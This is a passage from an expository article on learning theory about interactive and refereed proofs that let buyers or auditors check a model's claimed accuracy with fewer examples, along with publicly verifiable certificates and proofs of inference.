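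Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to functions with d separate cut-offs. The verifier tests all d pairs of groups at once, using on the order of √d examples, while learning takes on the order of d. For d = 10,000, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee has α = 2, so the accepted function may have up to twice the lowest possible loss, plus ε. They show that learning with this weaker guarantee still takes about d examples, so the saving comes from the prover's help.

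### Borrowing the prover's labels

In another of their protocols, the verifier learns from labels that the prover supplies. The protocol assumes that unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and that the prover can label any of them.

1. The verifier collects as many unlabelled inputs as its learning algorithm needs.
2. It mixes in a few inputs whose labels it already knows, and sends them all to the prover.
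3. The prover labels everything.
4. The verifier rejects if any of the known labels is wrong. Otherwise it runs the learning algorithm on the prover's labels.

A prover that falsifies 5% of the labels escapes detection by 60 hidden examples with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. One that falsifies a smaller share is more likely to escape, so the learning algorithm must tolerate a few false labels, as algorithms that pick the function with the fewest errors on the sample do. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 5%, learning takes about 400,000 labels, again ignoring constants, but the verifier has to obtain only about 60 of them itself.

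A more elaborate protocol handles functions that are weighted sums of a few parities. The learning algorithm needs labels for inputs it chooses, but the verifier has only random examples, so the verifier asks the prover for those labels. The verifier constructs the inputs so that some match its own examples, without the prover knowing which.

The verifier in this protocol needs more examples as n, the number of input bits, grows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence. To find a parity whose weight is within a small constant of the largest, its verifier needs a constant number of random examples, regardless of n. For functions that depend on only k of the n bits, it needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples. The paper also gives a protocol for a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random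 examples alone, though the protocol's error may exceed the best possible by a factor that grows slowly with n.

Gur and colleagues also show why the honest prover has to be efficient. If the prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for every class of yes-or-no functions, and the theory no longer distinguishes easy classes from hard ones.

For some classes of functions, a verifier working with an efficient prover needs about as many examples as learning would take, whatever data the prover has. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct such a class, in which every function assigns the label 0 to exactly half the inputs. They consider distributions where the true label is always 1, so the best function is the one that assigns 0 to the rarest inputs. To recognise that function, the verifier has to use its own examples to find out which inputs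 are common in its population, because it can't trust the prover to tell it.

### Two provers, one of them honest

For the protein models, even 60 experiments may be too many. Canetti and colleagues reduce the number to one by adding a second prover. In their setting, called refereed learning, a learner has to choose the better of two models with the help of two provers. At least one prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which. The provers could be the rival sellers of the two models.

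The learner draws inputs from the known distribution and sends them to both provers. For each input, each prover reports what it claims are the correct answer and both models' outputs. Where the reports agree, they must be right, since one prover is honest. If they differ anywhere, the learner checks one disputed value to find out which prover lied, then uses the other prover's reports for every input.

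To choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better model's, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 inputs. With a single prover, it would also have to obtain about 100 correct answers itself, ignoring constants, whereas with two provers it makes at most one check.

The provers can save experiments too, because only inputs on which the two models differ affect the choice. Suppose that, on top of the one-point margin, the learner accepts a relative increase of up to 10% over the better model's error rate. The provers then run the models on about 10,100 inputs but need the correct answer for only about 101.

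Comparing two models is harder when both are very accurate. If one errs on one input in a million and the other on three, a sample of 10,000 will probably show no difference. Canetti and colleagues have the provers supply random inputs on which the models differ, in a way that lets the learner detect a biased selection. The learner again makes a single check, and the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better one's. But unless the provers already know something useful about the models, they may have to examine every possible input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of 100 bits. Canetti and colleagues prove that, if certain standard problems are as hard as researchers believe, no general method can avoid exponential work, even when the provers can inspect the models' code.

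All these guarantees fail if both provers lie in the same way. Rival sellers have a reason to expose each other, but two sellers who collude can make the learner choose either model.

### A certificate that each buyer can check

In an interactive proof, the owner has to answer each buyer's questions. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), the owner instead publishes the model once, with a certificate that every buyer can check on their own data.

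The method applies to learning algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages. Gradient descent is an example, since each step uses the average gradient of the loss at the current parameters. The owner publishes the k estimates that the algorithm used. A buyer reruns the algorithm on these numbers to find which average it needed at each step, then tests whether each estimate is also accurate, to within a tolerance τ, on the buyer's own data.

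The buyer needs less data than the owner because the certificate is fixed before the buyer draws a sample, so the buyer can test all k estimates on the same sample. About 2,600 data points are enough to estimate 10,000 averages of quantities between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, which is 3.5 times as many as for one average. The owner's algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers, so reusing the same data can make later answers inaccurate. With the best known general methods, the data the owner needs grows roughly as √k, while the data the buyer needs grows as log k.

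Soundness holds for whatever distribution the buyer's data comes from. If the buyer accepts, the model is a valid result of the algorithm for that distribution, even if the owner trained it on different data. A buyer with an unusual population may have to reject, because completeness assumes that the owner and buyer draw their data from the same distribution.

The method saves data but not computation, since the buyer has to rerun the algorithm. For a large neural network, that could take about as much computation as the training did. A valid certificate also doesn't exclude a poor model if the algorithm sometimes produces one when run correctly. For algorithms that make random choices, Ngo and Kim's proof covers only those that draw their random numbers in a fixed number of stages, and it treats a cryptographic hash function as if it were perfectly random. Soundness for these algorithms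 holds only against owners with limited computing power.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptographers have developed another kind of proof about models, which is easy to confuse with these. The owner first commits to a model's weights, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and then proves for each output that the committed model produced it from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

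This proof does not show whether the output is correct. If a model wrongly gives 106 as the GCD of 212 and 159, its owner can still prove that the model output 106.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a company could prove it ran the agreed training procedure and still deliver a bad model, because the data was poor or the training went badly. Similarly, an owner can prove that a model scored 95% on a particular dataset, but the owner may have chosen an easy dataset. Couteau and colleagues note that work on verifiable machine learning has mostly concerned proving that computations like these were done correctly, rather than proving statistical claims about models.

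The two kinds of proof can complement each other. Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner can't change the model after learning the audit inputs, and a commitment to the weights could enforce this. After the audit, proofs of inference could stop the owner from answering customers with a cheaper model. A customer would then know that an answer came from a model whose audited score was about 95%, but not whether that answer was correct.
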